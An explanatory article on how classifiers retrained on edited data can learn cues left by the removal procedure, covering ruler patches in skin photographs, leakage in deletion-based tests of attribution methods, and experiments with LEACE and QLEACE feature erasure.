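# Shortcut learning when a model is retrained on edited data: how a classifier can pick up cues left by the removal procedure

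## Shortcuts, feature removal and retraining

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on cues that accompany the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. An obvious remedy is to delete the cue from the data and retrain the model, but deletion usually leaves its own mark, such as a blank patch in an image or the same number repeated down a column. If that mark appears more often in one class than in another, the retrained model can use it as a new shortcut. The problem also affects researchers who delete part of the data for other reasons, such as measuring how much a model relies on it.

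The models discussed here are classifiers, programs that assign an example (a photograph, an X-ray, a row of a table) to one of a fixed set of classes. An example's label is its correct class, such as "malignant" or "benign" for a photograph of a mole. The features are whatever the classifier can use. In a table they are the columns, and in an image they are the pixels or larger things made of pixels, such as an outline or a background. Developers collect labelled examples, usually split them at random into a training set and a test set, and let an algorithm adjust the classifier until it labels the training set well. Then they measure its accuracy on the test set, which the algorithm has not used.

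A random split can fail to expose a flawed rule because the training and test sets come from the same source. Any accident of collection recurs in both, so a rule that exploits it scores well on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. The paper gives the toy example of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the classes in these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and location. The training data therefore could not show the network that shape was the intended rule. A small neural network learned location instead. It did well on new images with the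 same layout but fell to random guessing on images where location no longer matched class.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule a model learns and "shortcut feature" for the cue behind it. Others, including Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, use "shortcut" for the cue itself, which is more convenient when deciding what to delete. In that sense, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the model's purpose. For example, grass is a shortcut if the model must recognise cows on a beach, but a useful cue if it will only be used on images of cows in pastures.

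### Two documented shortcuts

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text in the corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that one type of classifier recognised many horses by this tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the classifier's prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network tested on the same pictures hardly reacted to the missing tag, so a model does not necessarily use a cue that is present in the data. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that organisers and entrants overlooked the tags for many years. Researchers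 call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The second case is medical. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so identifying the hospital would help a model considerably in predicting the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of test images from each of these two systems. One available cue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, often in a site-specific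 way.

To measure how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia, the team ranked patients by hospital and scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a model places a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The ranking scored 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The most convincing evidence comes from resampling the patients to control the pneumonia rates. When the hospital predicted pneumonia more strongly, the network did better on images from the two hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. With equal rates at both hospitals, it scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on their images and 0.641 on Indiana's.

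### Why people remove a feature and train again

The most common motive for removing a feature and retraining is to stop a model from using an unwanted cue. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports an example by Paul Yi and collaborators, who used 40,561 X-rays of arms, wrists and hands. Radiographers add lettering to X-rays to identify themselves or to tell right from left. The team trained one network on the original images, one on images with a black box over the lettering, and one on the lettering alone. The network trained on the lettering alone told normal from abnormal images better than chance, with an AUC of 0.638. Covering the lettering raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.857, and heatmaps of what the networks emphasised shifted from the lettering (89% of the 500 maps a radiologist inspected) to bones and other anatomy (91%).

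The result is encouraging, and the heatmaps suggest that the second network did not simply switch to using the boxes, but comparing the three networks does not completely rule this out. A black box hides the text but can still reveal where the lettering was and how large it was. Training a fourth network on the boxes alone would have shown how much a classifier could learn from those cues.

People also remove features for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A hospital may strip names, dates or faces from its records to protect patients before anyone trains a model on them. Researchers also delete features to learn how much each one matters. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in network-traffic data, describes work by Wang and colleagues, who removed one frequency band after another from images (roughly, the coarse or the fine detail) and inferred from the change in performance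 what an image classifier depended on. Others delete features to test an explanation. If a method identifies certain pixels as the basis for a prediction, deleting them should make the model perform worse.

For either kind of measurement, one could run the old classifier on the edited images. However, a classifier trained without blank patches may misclassify a patched image just because the image looks unlike anything in its training set. Retraining on edited data removes this mismatch, but it also lets the new model learn which class the patches go with.

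A shortcut can be countered without editing any images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, quote an earlier warning from dermatology researchers that pre-processing may "erroneously introduce changes" that mislead a network. They leave rulers and ink marks in their skin photographs and change the training. A second classifier tries to detect the ruler from the main network's internal representation of the image, and the main network is trained to make that detection fail. They report notably less bias. The method requires a record of which images contain a ruler, which they made by hand. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, regard such annotation as too expensive across many hospitals with inconsistent records. Deleting a known cue from the images has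 its own drawbacks, but it works with any model and any training method, which probably explains much of its appeal.

### A ruler in a skin photograph

Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a mole to show its size, and there is good evidence that rulers can mislead a classifier. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars of six designs to photographs of 130 lesions, 107 of them benign. A commercially approved network correctly classified 87.9% of the benign lesions when no bar was present. Four of the six designs reduced that share to between 0% and 43.9%. The lesions were the same throughout, so the bars must have caused the change. The likely reason is an association between rulers and melanoma in the network's training data, though the experiment does not test for it.

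Suppose a clinic has 1,000 skin photographs, 500 malignant and 500 benign. A ruler appears in 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones, so the rule "ruler means malignant, no ruler means benign" is right for 80% of the photographs. The clinic wants a model that relies on the skin, so a technician paints a flat beige patch over every ruler, and the clinic trains a new classifier on the edited photographs.

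Removing the rulers left patches in the same places, in 400 malignant photographs and 100 benign ones. A classifier that labels every patched photograph malignant would be right about 80% of them. This could happen without the technician knowing a single diagnosis, because he put patches wherever there were rulers, and the rulers were already correlated with the diagnosis.

Putting a similar patch on the photographs that never had a ruler fixes the problem in this simple case. Patching a random half of them adds 50 patches to the malignant photographs and 200 to the benign ones, which lowers the rule's accuracy to 65%. When every photograph has a patch, the rule labels every photograph malignant and is right half the time.

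| Version of the data | Malignant photographs with the mark | Benign photographs with the mark | Accuracy of "mark means malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (the mark is a ruler) | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| Every ruler painted over (the mark is a patch) | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| Half of the ruler-free photographs patched as well | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 65% |
| Every photograph patched | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |

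The extra patches need to be similar in position, size and texture to those left by removing the rulers. If the rulers always lay along the lower edge and the extra patches are placed anywhere, a patch along the lower edge still points to a malignant lesion.

An ordinary test set would not expose the problem, because the clinic would paint over the rulers in those images too, and the patch rule would again score 80%. At a practice that uses no rulers and paints over nothing, no image would contain a patch, so a model that relied on patches alone would call every melanoma benign. A real classifier would presumably use both the patch and what it can detect in the lesion, so its failure would be less complete and harder to notice.

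### What the retrained model may be using

Say the clinic's new classifier reaches 85% on edited test photographs. That figure is compatible with three quite different situations.

The classifier may be using remaining signal, meaning information that the edit did not remove. This includes the colour and border of the lesion, which the clinic hoped it would use, but also any unwanted tick marks that stick out from under the paint.

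The retrained model may have switched to a substitute cue that was in the original photographs all along but mattered little while the ruler was there. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, cites earlier work that listed ink markings, hair and the borders of the frame as suspected shortcuts, along with rulers. A doctor worried enough to measure a mole may well also circle it in ink. Substitutes were also available in the chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 35.7 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token would therefore probably not have hidden the hospital. However, they did not cover it and retrain, so their result doesn't show whether a new model would have used the substitutes. The regions also overlap in what they reflect, since a deep network's response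 at one spot depends on much of the surrounding image.

Or the classifier may be using an edit trace, a detectable mark that the removal procedure left behind, like the beige patch. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar cue, although it came from preparing the photographs rather than from deleting anything. Their neural network accepted only square images, so the photographs were padded at the borders. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed the cue when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, but found it with a clustering program that sorted the heatmaps into groups.

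An edit trace, unlike remaining signal or a substitute cue, would not exist if nobody had edited the data. Beige patches are edit traces, whereas ink circles and lesion borders were already in the images. Remaining signal and substitute cues are harder to distinguish because both were there from the start. A cue is remaining signal if the first model already used it and a substitute if only the retrained model does, so one has to examine both models to find out which it is.

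The right response depends on where the 85% comes from. If it comes from the lesion itself, the clinic can be satisfied. If it comes from a substitute cue, the clinic has more to remove, and if it comes from an edit trace, the clinic has to do the removal differently.

### Masks, fill-ins and attribution scores

An editor removing something from an example must decide where to delete and what to put there instead. A mask records the first decision as a pattern of ones and zeros that marks which features of the example were removed. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes a process for masking rulers in which software searches for straight-edged bars and tick marks, and annotators then correct the result by hand, particularly where a ruler is distorted or partly hidden. The resulting mask has the shape of the ruler, so filling it with one flat colour leaves the ruler's silhouette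 in the picture.

The second decision is the imputation, meaning the values that replace the removed ones. These may be a constant such as black or zero, an average, or a generated patch of plausible skin. Müller and colleagues built a system that learns both decisions, with one network to locate the suspicious cue and another to paint the replacement. They tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object, to which they had added a coloured dot whose colour matched the class. Training on the dotted images cut a classifier's accuracy on clean ones from 75.1% to 28.5%, and the system brought it back to 70.5%. The system recoloured the dots but left them in place, which was enough because only the colour was informative. When the dot's position matched the class instead, recolouring would not have helped, and the system painted background over the dots, raising accuracy from 41.9% to 69.0%.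 It was less effective against a watermark spread across the whole image, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%, compared with 78.9% for a classifier trained on clean images.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which features to delete, so researchers choose them with an attribution method, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's prediction. For images, the scores are usually drawn as a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tags, starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it, and the shares add up to the output. The scores depend on the method as well as on the model. *CAMEO* notes that its method, GradCAM++, reacts strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and therefore keeps highlighting a ruler in the corner of the photographs, so a bright ruler on a heatmap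 is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

Such doubts led researchers to test attribution methods by deletion. In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), they delete the features with the highest attribution scores, train a new model on the edited data and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the scores vary between images, the mask of deleted features does too.

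## Theory: when an edit carries the label

A retrained classifier can use an edit trace only if the mask is related to the label and can be at least partly recovered from the edited example. The first condition means that knowing where the editor deleted something helps in guessing the class. The second is necessary because the classifier never sees the mask itself. The clinic's beige patches met both conditions. Patching every photograph in the same way would remove the relation between mask and label, and replacing each ruler with perfectly convincing skin would make the mask impossible to recover.

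Both conditions can hold even when the editor is careful. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is in the left or right half of an image. A good attribution method gives its highest scores to the object's pixels. A test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels therefore blanks out the object, leaving a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A classifier retrained on these images can get high accuracy from the position of the hole. Someone who expected accuracy to fall sharply would wrongly conclude that the attribution method had missed the important pixels.

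Rong and colleagues generalise the example with an equation that separates the information in the mask from that in the remaining pixel values.

### Measuring information in bits

The equation relies on two quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because one can usually guess the result. For any variable with two possible values, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

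H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The second is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), where H(B | A) is the average entropy that remains in B once A is known. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so I(A; B) = I(B; A).

Half the photographs in the clinic's data are malignant, so the initial uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. After the technician paints over the rulers, 80% of the patched photographs and 20% of the unpatched ones are malignant. The remaining uncertainty in either group is H(0.2) = 0.722 bits, so knowing whether a photograph is patched gives 0.278 bits of information about the diagnosis. Patching a random half of the ruler-free photographs as well reduces this to 0.091 bits, and patching all of them reduces it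 to zero.

The conditional mutual information I(A; B | D) is the number of bits that A adds about B for someone who already knows D.

### The leakage identity

Let C be the label, x the original example, M the mask and x′ the edited example with its fill-in. The retrained classifier sees only x′, so the mutual information I(x′; C) limits how well it can predict C. Rong and colleagues call this quantity the evaluation outcome.

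Now imagine someone who has both the edited example and the mask. There are two ways to count what this person knows about the label. One can start with the edited example and add whatever the mask contributes beyond it:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′).

Or one can start with the mask and add whatever the edited example contributes:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M).

The total is the same either way. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and moving one term across gives the identity:

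I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the edited example adds about the label once the mask is known. This is what a deletion test is supposed to measure. The second term, the mask information, is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The third term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would still add about the label once the edited example is known, so it is large when the mask is hard to infer from the edited example.

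When the mask information is larger than the mitigator, the outcome is higher than the feature information alone would make it. Rong and colleagues call this effect class information leakage. It is still a concern in tests of attribution methods. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supplements the standard deletion tests with one designed to limit leakage through the shape of the mask.

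The two conditions at the start of this section follow from the identity. The difference between the mask information and the mitigator can be written in two equivalent ways:

I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′) = I(x′; M) − I(x′; M | C).

If the mask is unrelated to the label, the first term on the left is zero. If the mask is unrelated to the edited example, the first term on the right is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so in both cases the difference is zero or less, and there is no leakage.

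The identity holds whichever features the editor deletes, but the effect on a test depends on the order of deletion. In the left/right example, the test deletes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), and leakage makes a good attribution method look bad. When the least relevant pixels are deleted first (LeRF), high accuracy is taken as evidence for a method, so leakage can make a useless method look good. Rong and colleagues describe an attribution map that blanks pixels from the top down in one class and from the bottom up in the other. The map identifies no important pixels, but it could get a perfect score because a retrained classifier could predict the class from the shape of the blank area.

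### Visible and hidden fill-ins

The size of the mitigator depends on the fill-in. With what Rong and colleagues call invertible imputation, the edited example shows exactly which features the editor removed and what values the others had. Filling the removed pixels with a reserved value that never occurs naturally has this effect. The edited example then determines the mask, so H(M | x′) = 0. Because the mitigator lies between zero and H(M | x′), it is also zero, and all the mask information goes into the outcome.

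The opposite case is minimally revealing imputation. Ideally the edited example would be independent of the mask, but this is generally impossible, because the remaining pixels and the mask are related through the class if both depend on it. Rong and colleagues therefore ask for something slightly weaker. The edited example must contain no information about the mask within each class, so I(x′; M | C) = 0, and almost none across all classes together, so I(x′; M) ≈ 0. The difference between the mask information and the mitigator is then close to zero, and the outcome is approximately the feature information.

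For example, suppose a fair coin flip determines whether each image is labeled "left" or "right". An editor blanks one half of each image, and the blanked half matches the label 90% of the time. The pixels in the other half are noise, so the feature information is zero. Knowing which half is blank reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the mask information is 0.531 bits.

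If the blanks are solid black, anyone can see which half the editor removed. The mitigator is zero, the edited images carry 0.531 bits about the label, and a classifier that predicts the label from the position of the blank half is right 90% of the time. If the editor instead fills the blank half with noise that looks exactly like the rest, the mask is as closely related to the label as before, but the mitigator is now also 0.531 bits and cancels the mask information, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the fill-in is detectable in a random 50% of the images, the edited images carry an amount of label information between these two cases.

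| | Solid black fill | Fill detectable in half the images | Undetectable fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mask information | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Mitigator | 0 bits | 0.266 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Outcome (what x′ carries about the label) | 0.531 bits | 0.266 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible accuracy | 90% | 70% | 50% |

### Uniform, input-dependent and label-dependent edits

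These numbers are the same whatever caused the 90% match. If the original images had an object in the half that the editor blanked, the information was there before the edit. But if the originals were also pure noise, the editor must have used the labels, and the edit added 0.531 bits to images that had contained none.

The data processing inequality makes this distinction precise. If someone computes Z from X with no other source of information about C, then Z cannot carry more information about C than X does, even if the computation uses random numbers. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains that processing can make a computation tractable or reduce the impact of noise, but cannot create information.

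A uniform edit is either the same for every example or random and independent of both the input and the label. In both cases the mask information is zero, so the trace alone doesn't help a classifier predict the label. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) propose that deletion tests in general should aim to make the mask uninformative about the class, rather than try to hide it as Rong and colleagues do. They argue that the outcome will then approximately equal the feature information.

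The identity shows that this also requires a small mitigator. Suppose an editor crops each image to its left or right half at random and presents the crop without saying which half it is. The task is again to say which side of the original image the object was on. The crop alone shows only whether the object is in the kept half, and knowing only which half was kept reveals nothing about the answer, but the two together determine it. The feature information is therefore 1 bit, the mask information is 0 and the mitigator is 1 bit, which leaves an outcome of 0. Making the mask uninformative prevents the outcome from exceeding the feature information, but the outcome can still fall well below it.

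An input-dependent edit is computed from the example. It might patch over each ruler or blank out the pixels that an attribution method scores highest. The edit's mask can be closely related to the label because the input is. By the data processing inequality, an edited example cannot carry more information about the label than the original did. The clinic's patches correlated with the diagnosis only because the rulers did.

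However, the limit is set by the original example, not by the features that survive the edit. In Rong and colleagues' left/right example, the editor deletes every pixel of the object, but the position of the hole still shows where the object was. The hole adds no information, but it preserves information that the deletion was supposed to destroy, which undermines a test that relies on the deletion.

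An input-dependent edit can also make individual surviving features more informative than before. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for features that are strong evidence for one class and weaker evidence for another. Suppose a classifier distinguishes foxes, cats and other animals, and pointed ears are strong evidence for a fox but weak evidence for a cat. The edit deletes the ears from fox pictures because they get a high positive score there. In cat pictures they can get a negative score, because they make "fox" more likely, and the edit then leaves them in. Pointed ears are therefore a much better sign of a cat after the edit than before.

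Cai and colleagues treat this as residual information in features that nobody removed. That is true of the cat pictures, but the ears became so informative only because the editor had deleted them from the fox pictures. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the choice of what to delete, and the remaining signal is harder to distinguish from the edit trace here than it was for the beige patches.

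When an edit depends on the true label, the data processing inequality no longer applies, so the edited example can contain information about the label that the input did not. Some experiments introduce this dependence deliberately by erasing a different feature from each class. It can also arise by accident, because most attribution methods require the user to specify which class to explain. If a researcher asks for the evidence in favour of the true class, the resulting mask depends on the label.

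Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a few features chosen in this way can predict the label better than all the features together. Their example has an input of two numbers. The first, x₁, is random between 0 and 1, the second, x₂, is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 0 otherwise. The editor shows whichever number makes the true label look more likely and hides the other. If x₁ is 0.2 and the label is 1, the two numbers together give that label a probability of 35%. The probability from x₂ alone is 50%, so the editor hides x₁.

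A retrained classifier could gain even more from this editor. The editor leaves an x₁ above 0.5 visible only when the label is 1, and an x₁ below 0.5 visible only when the label is 0, so a visible x₁ determines the label. The best possible accuracy is 62.5% on the original pairs and 81.25% on the edited ones, even though half the numbers are missing.

Jethani and colleagues also looked for the effect in electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They used several popular attribution methods to explain the true label, then predicted the label from only the highest-ranked features. On all three datasets, many of the methods yielded better predictions from part of the input than from all of it. The classifier making these predictions was trained on random deletions, so it could not have learned to associate particular masks with particular labels. The predictions probably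 improved because the masks hid evidence against the true label. For example, hiding "denies" in a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain" could make readmission look much more likely than it is.

Some of the gain could also have come from errors in that classifier. To check, the team used two methods whose masks do not depend on the label and so cannot leak it on average. These methods showed slight gains in two cases, which must have been due to error, but the gains were smaller than those of the label-dependent methods. This suggests that leakage explains most of the effect.

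Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true class makes the edit depend only on the input again, because the prediction is computed from the input. On average, the selected features then cannot predict the label better than the whole input can. For individual examples, they can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is.

| Kind of edit | Largest possible mask information | Can the edited data carry more label information than the original? | Example |
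|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | No | The same patch on every photograph |
| Input-dependent | As much as the input carries about the label | No | A patch over each ruler |
| Label-dependent | All the information in the label | Yes | Blanking the left half of one class and the right half of the other |

### Masks computed by a trained network

A mask from a trained network is formally input-dependent, but the network has learned to predict labels, and its mask can encode those predictions. The clearest case is L2X, an explanation method that trains two networks together. The selector takes the whole input and picks out a few features, and the predictor must classify the example from those features alone.

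Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and let its selector show the predictor only one pixel of each image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel does not contain enough detail to tell a 3 from an 8, so the selector was classifying the digit and encoding the answer in its choice of pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this choice can encode 784 different messages, and only ten are needed to identify a digit.

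They also prove that the training procedure rewards this. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the selector pays a penalty for every feature it shows. The selector then does best by showing at most one feature and using that choice as a code for the label. When the input leaves some doubt about the label, combinations of features can also encode the degree of doubt.

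This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the digit was already recognisable in the original image and the mask only made it easier to read. Ordinary mutual information does not capture this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative that measures how much an input improves the best predictions from a restricted set of models. They compare an encrypted message with its plain text. Both carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore increases usable information while leaving mutual information unchanged. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats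 the claim that deterministic processing cannot increase information as a seeming paradox, and likewise resolves it by limiting the observer's computing power.

Like the decryption program, the selector does the difficult part, which is recognising the digit. The predictor only has to detect which pixel is visible. A retrained network may therefore do better on edited data than the old one did on the originals even if the editor never used a label, so such an improvement does not prove that the edit depended on the label.

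The data processing inequality also assumes that the network has finished training and that the examples are new to it. A network that masks its own training examples may have memorised some of their labels, and its masks could then contain information about the labels that the images do not. In that case, the masks would be more closely related to the label in the training set than in the test set.

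Attribution methods such as those tested with ROAR are not trained to convey information through their masks, so their training does not favor a code as efficient as L2X's. But the masks still depend on the original classifier's predictions, and a new network can learn that connection. Jethani and colleagues warn that ROAR can pick up predictions encoded this way, and Rong and colleagues found that masks from common attribution methods reveal a great deal about the class.

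### What the identity leaves open

Mutual information limits accuracy without determining it. For two equally common classes, Rong and colleagues give the bounds

(I + 1)/2 ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ H⁻¹(1 − I),

where H⁻¹ converts an entropy back into a probability of at least one half. The range arises because the same number of bits can be spread over the examples in different ways. The 0.531 bits in the earlier example allow an accuracy between 76.6% and 90%. The solid black fill reached the upper limit because it was equally reliable in every image. A trace that gave the class away completely in 53.1% of the images and was absent from the rest would also carry 0.531 bits, but it would allow only 76.6%. The clinic's patches, with just 0.278 bits, allow 80%. More bits usually mean higher accuracy, but not always.

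The bounds also describe the best possible classifier, and a real network may do much worse. It may miss a faint trace, or rely on an obvious one when the content would have been more informative but harder to learn. Classifiers also differ in which cues they pick up, as happened with the source tags on the horse photographs. Usable information is a more relevant measure, but calculating it requires specifying a set of models, and a network can represent more functions than it tends to learn.

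The feature information also needs careful interpretation, because it measures what the remaining values add once the mask is known, which can differ from what they reveal alone. Suppose that every malignant photograph at the clinic has a patch, no benign one does, and the lesion also makes the diagnosis certain. The lesion then adds nothing to the mask, so the feature information is zero. The mask information is 1 bit, and the mitigator is zero because the edited photograph already determines the diagnosis. By this calculation, all the information about the diagnosis is leakage, yet a classifier that ignored the patches could be right every time.

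The identity would still give 1 bit of leakage if the fill-in were flawless and left no trace to learn from, because the diagnosis could be inferred from the lesion and the mask from the diagnosis. Positive leakage therefore does not by itself show that a network relies on an edit trace. Showing that requires an experiment on the network, such as adding patches to benign photographs and checking whether its predictions change.

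## Controlled experiments: training on data with features erased

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, trained image classifiers on pictures from which they had erased some of the information about the class. This usually slowed learning. But with one erasure method, some networks did better on the edited pictures than the same kind of network did on the originals, apparently because the method had marked the pictures in each class differently.

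The experiment was meant to test whether neural networks learn simple statistics of their training data before complicated ones. The simplest statistic is the mean, which for images is the average value of each pixel within a class. The next simplest are the variances and covariances, which describe how much each pixel varies and which pixels tend to be bright together. Quirke and Belrose made these statistics the same in every class, so that a network could learn only from the remaining differences between classes.

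### Linear and quadratic erasure

Their first method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), gives every class the same mean. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal means are exactly what it takes to defeat linear classifiers, which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) than one that ignores the image. If they differ, some linear classifier can. The edit is

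r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean of all the images. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the image. Of all the edits of this type that equalise the means, LEACE changes the images least, as measured by the average squared change. With ten classes it removes at most nine directions. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it looks much the same afterwards.

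The second method, QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), equalises the covariances as well. That also defeats quadratic classifiers, which can use products of two pixel values. QLEACE needs a separate map for each class:

Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m.

Here mᵢ is the mean of class i, m is the common mean, and the matrix Aᵢ stretches and squeezes the class so that its covariances match a common target. Quirke and Belrose derive the target and the maps that change the images least. QLEACE is a label-dependent edit because the map applied to each image depends on its class. LEACE needs labels only to calculate a single map, which then applies to every image.

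Neither method tries to remove everything about the class. *MUtE* (2026) explains that complete erasure requires the whole distribution of edited examples to be the same in every class. Replacing every example with the same constant would achieve this but leave nothing to learn from. Methods that apply one map to all examples therefore have to trade erasure against usefulness. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), for instance, the erased concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the data.

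### How class-specific maps mark the images

Pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 255, so if each pixel is one dimension, all possible images lie inside a cube. QLEACE uses a different map for each class, and each map turns the cube into a different slanted box. Quirke and Belrose point out that a sufficiently flexible network may be able to tell the classes apart by their boxes. Many photographs contain some completely black or white pixels, which puts them on the surface of the cube and, after the edit, on the surface of their class's box. This probably makes the boxes easier to detect.

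An example with a single pixel shows how much information this can add. Suppose the pixel is either dark (0) or bright (1). It is bright in half of the cat pictures and 90% of the dog pictures, and the two classes are equally common. The best rule is to guess "dog" when the pixel is bright and "cat" when it is dark, which is right 70% of the time. QLEACE shifts and rescales each class to a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4:

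| | Mean and standard deviation before | Dark pixel becomes | Bright pixel becomes | Mean and standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Dogs | 0.9 and 0.3 | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.7 and 0.4 |

A linear or quadratic classifier can no longer achieve a lower loss than guessing. But all four new values are different, so a more flexible classifier can use them to identify the class every time. The pixel originally carried 0.15 bits of information about the class, and now it carries the full 1 bit. Because QLEACE changes the whole image, the edit trace here is the set of values that an image of each class can take, rather than a patch or a hole.

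Applying one map to both classes could not have this effect, because a dark pixel would get the same value whether the image showed a cat or a dog. Quirke and Belrose designed a variant on this principle, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE). It first applies LEACE. Then it finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average, deletes that direction from every image, and repeats the process. The drawback is that some of the quadratic information remains.

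Another method adjusted the pixels directly. An optimisation program changed the training images step by step until the means and covariances of the classes nearly matched, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. It kept every pixel within the normal range, so it could not produce differently shaped boxes. But because the program used the labels, the data processing inequality does not rule out other traces.

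### Measuring how hard the edited data are to learn

Quirke and Belrose used three datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFARNet, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On all three they trained multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, and LeNets, an early type of convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern designs, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged results over five runs with different random seeds.

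Their main measure was prequential description length, which is the length of the message needed to send a dataset's labels in batches when the sender and receiver already have the images. After each batch, both train a network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch, so better predictions make the message shorter. The total length corresponds to the area under a curve that plots the network's loss on new images against the amount of training data. A low score therefore means that the network learned the task from few examples. They also recorded the final loss after training on the full dataset.

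### What happened under each method

LEACE raised both the description length and the final loss for every type of network, by an amount that changed little with width or depth. Making a network wider than about 500 to 1,000 units did not help it overcome the erasure.

QLEACE generally slowed the simpler networks even more. The ConvNeXt and Swin networks also learned more slowly at first with QLEACE than with any other method. But after about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss fell sharply and ended below that of the same networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". It also occurred in multilayer perceptrons with two or three layers on CIFARNet, so it does not require a modern design.

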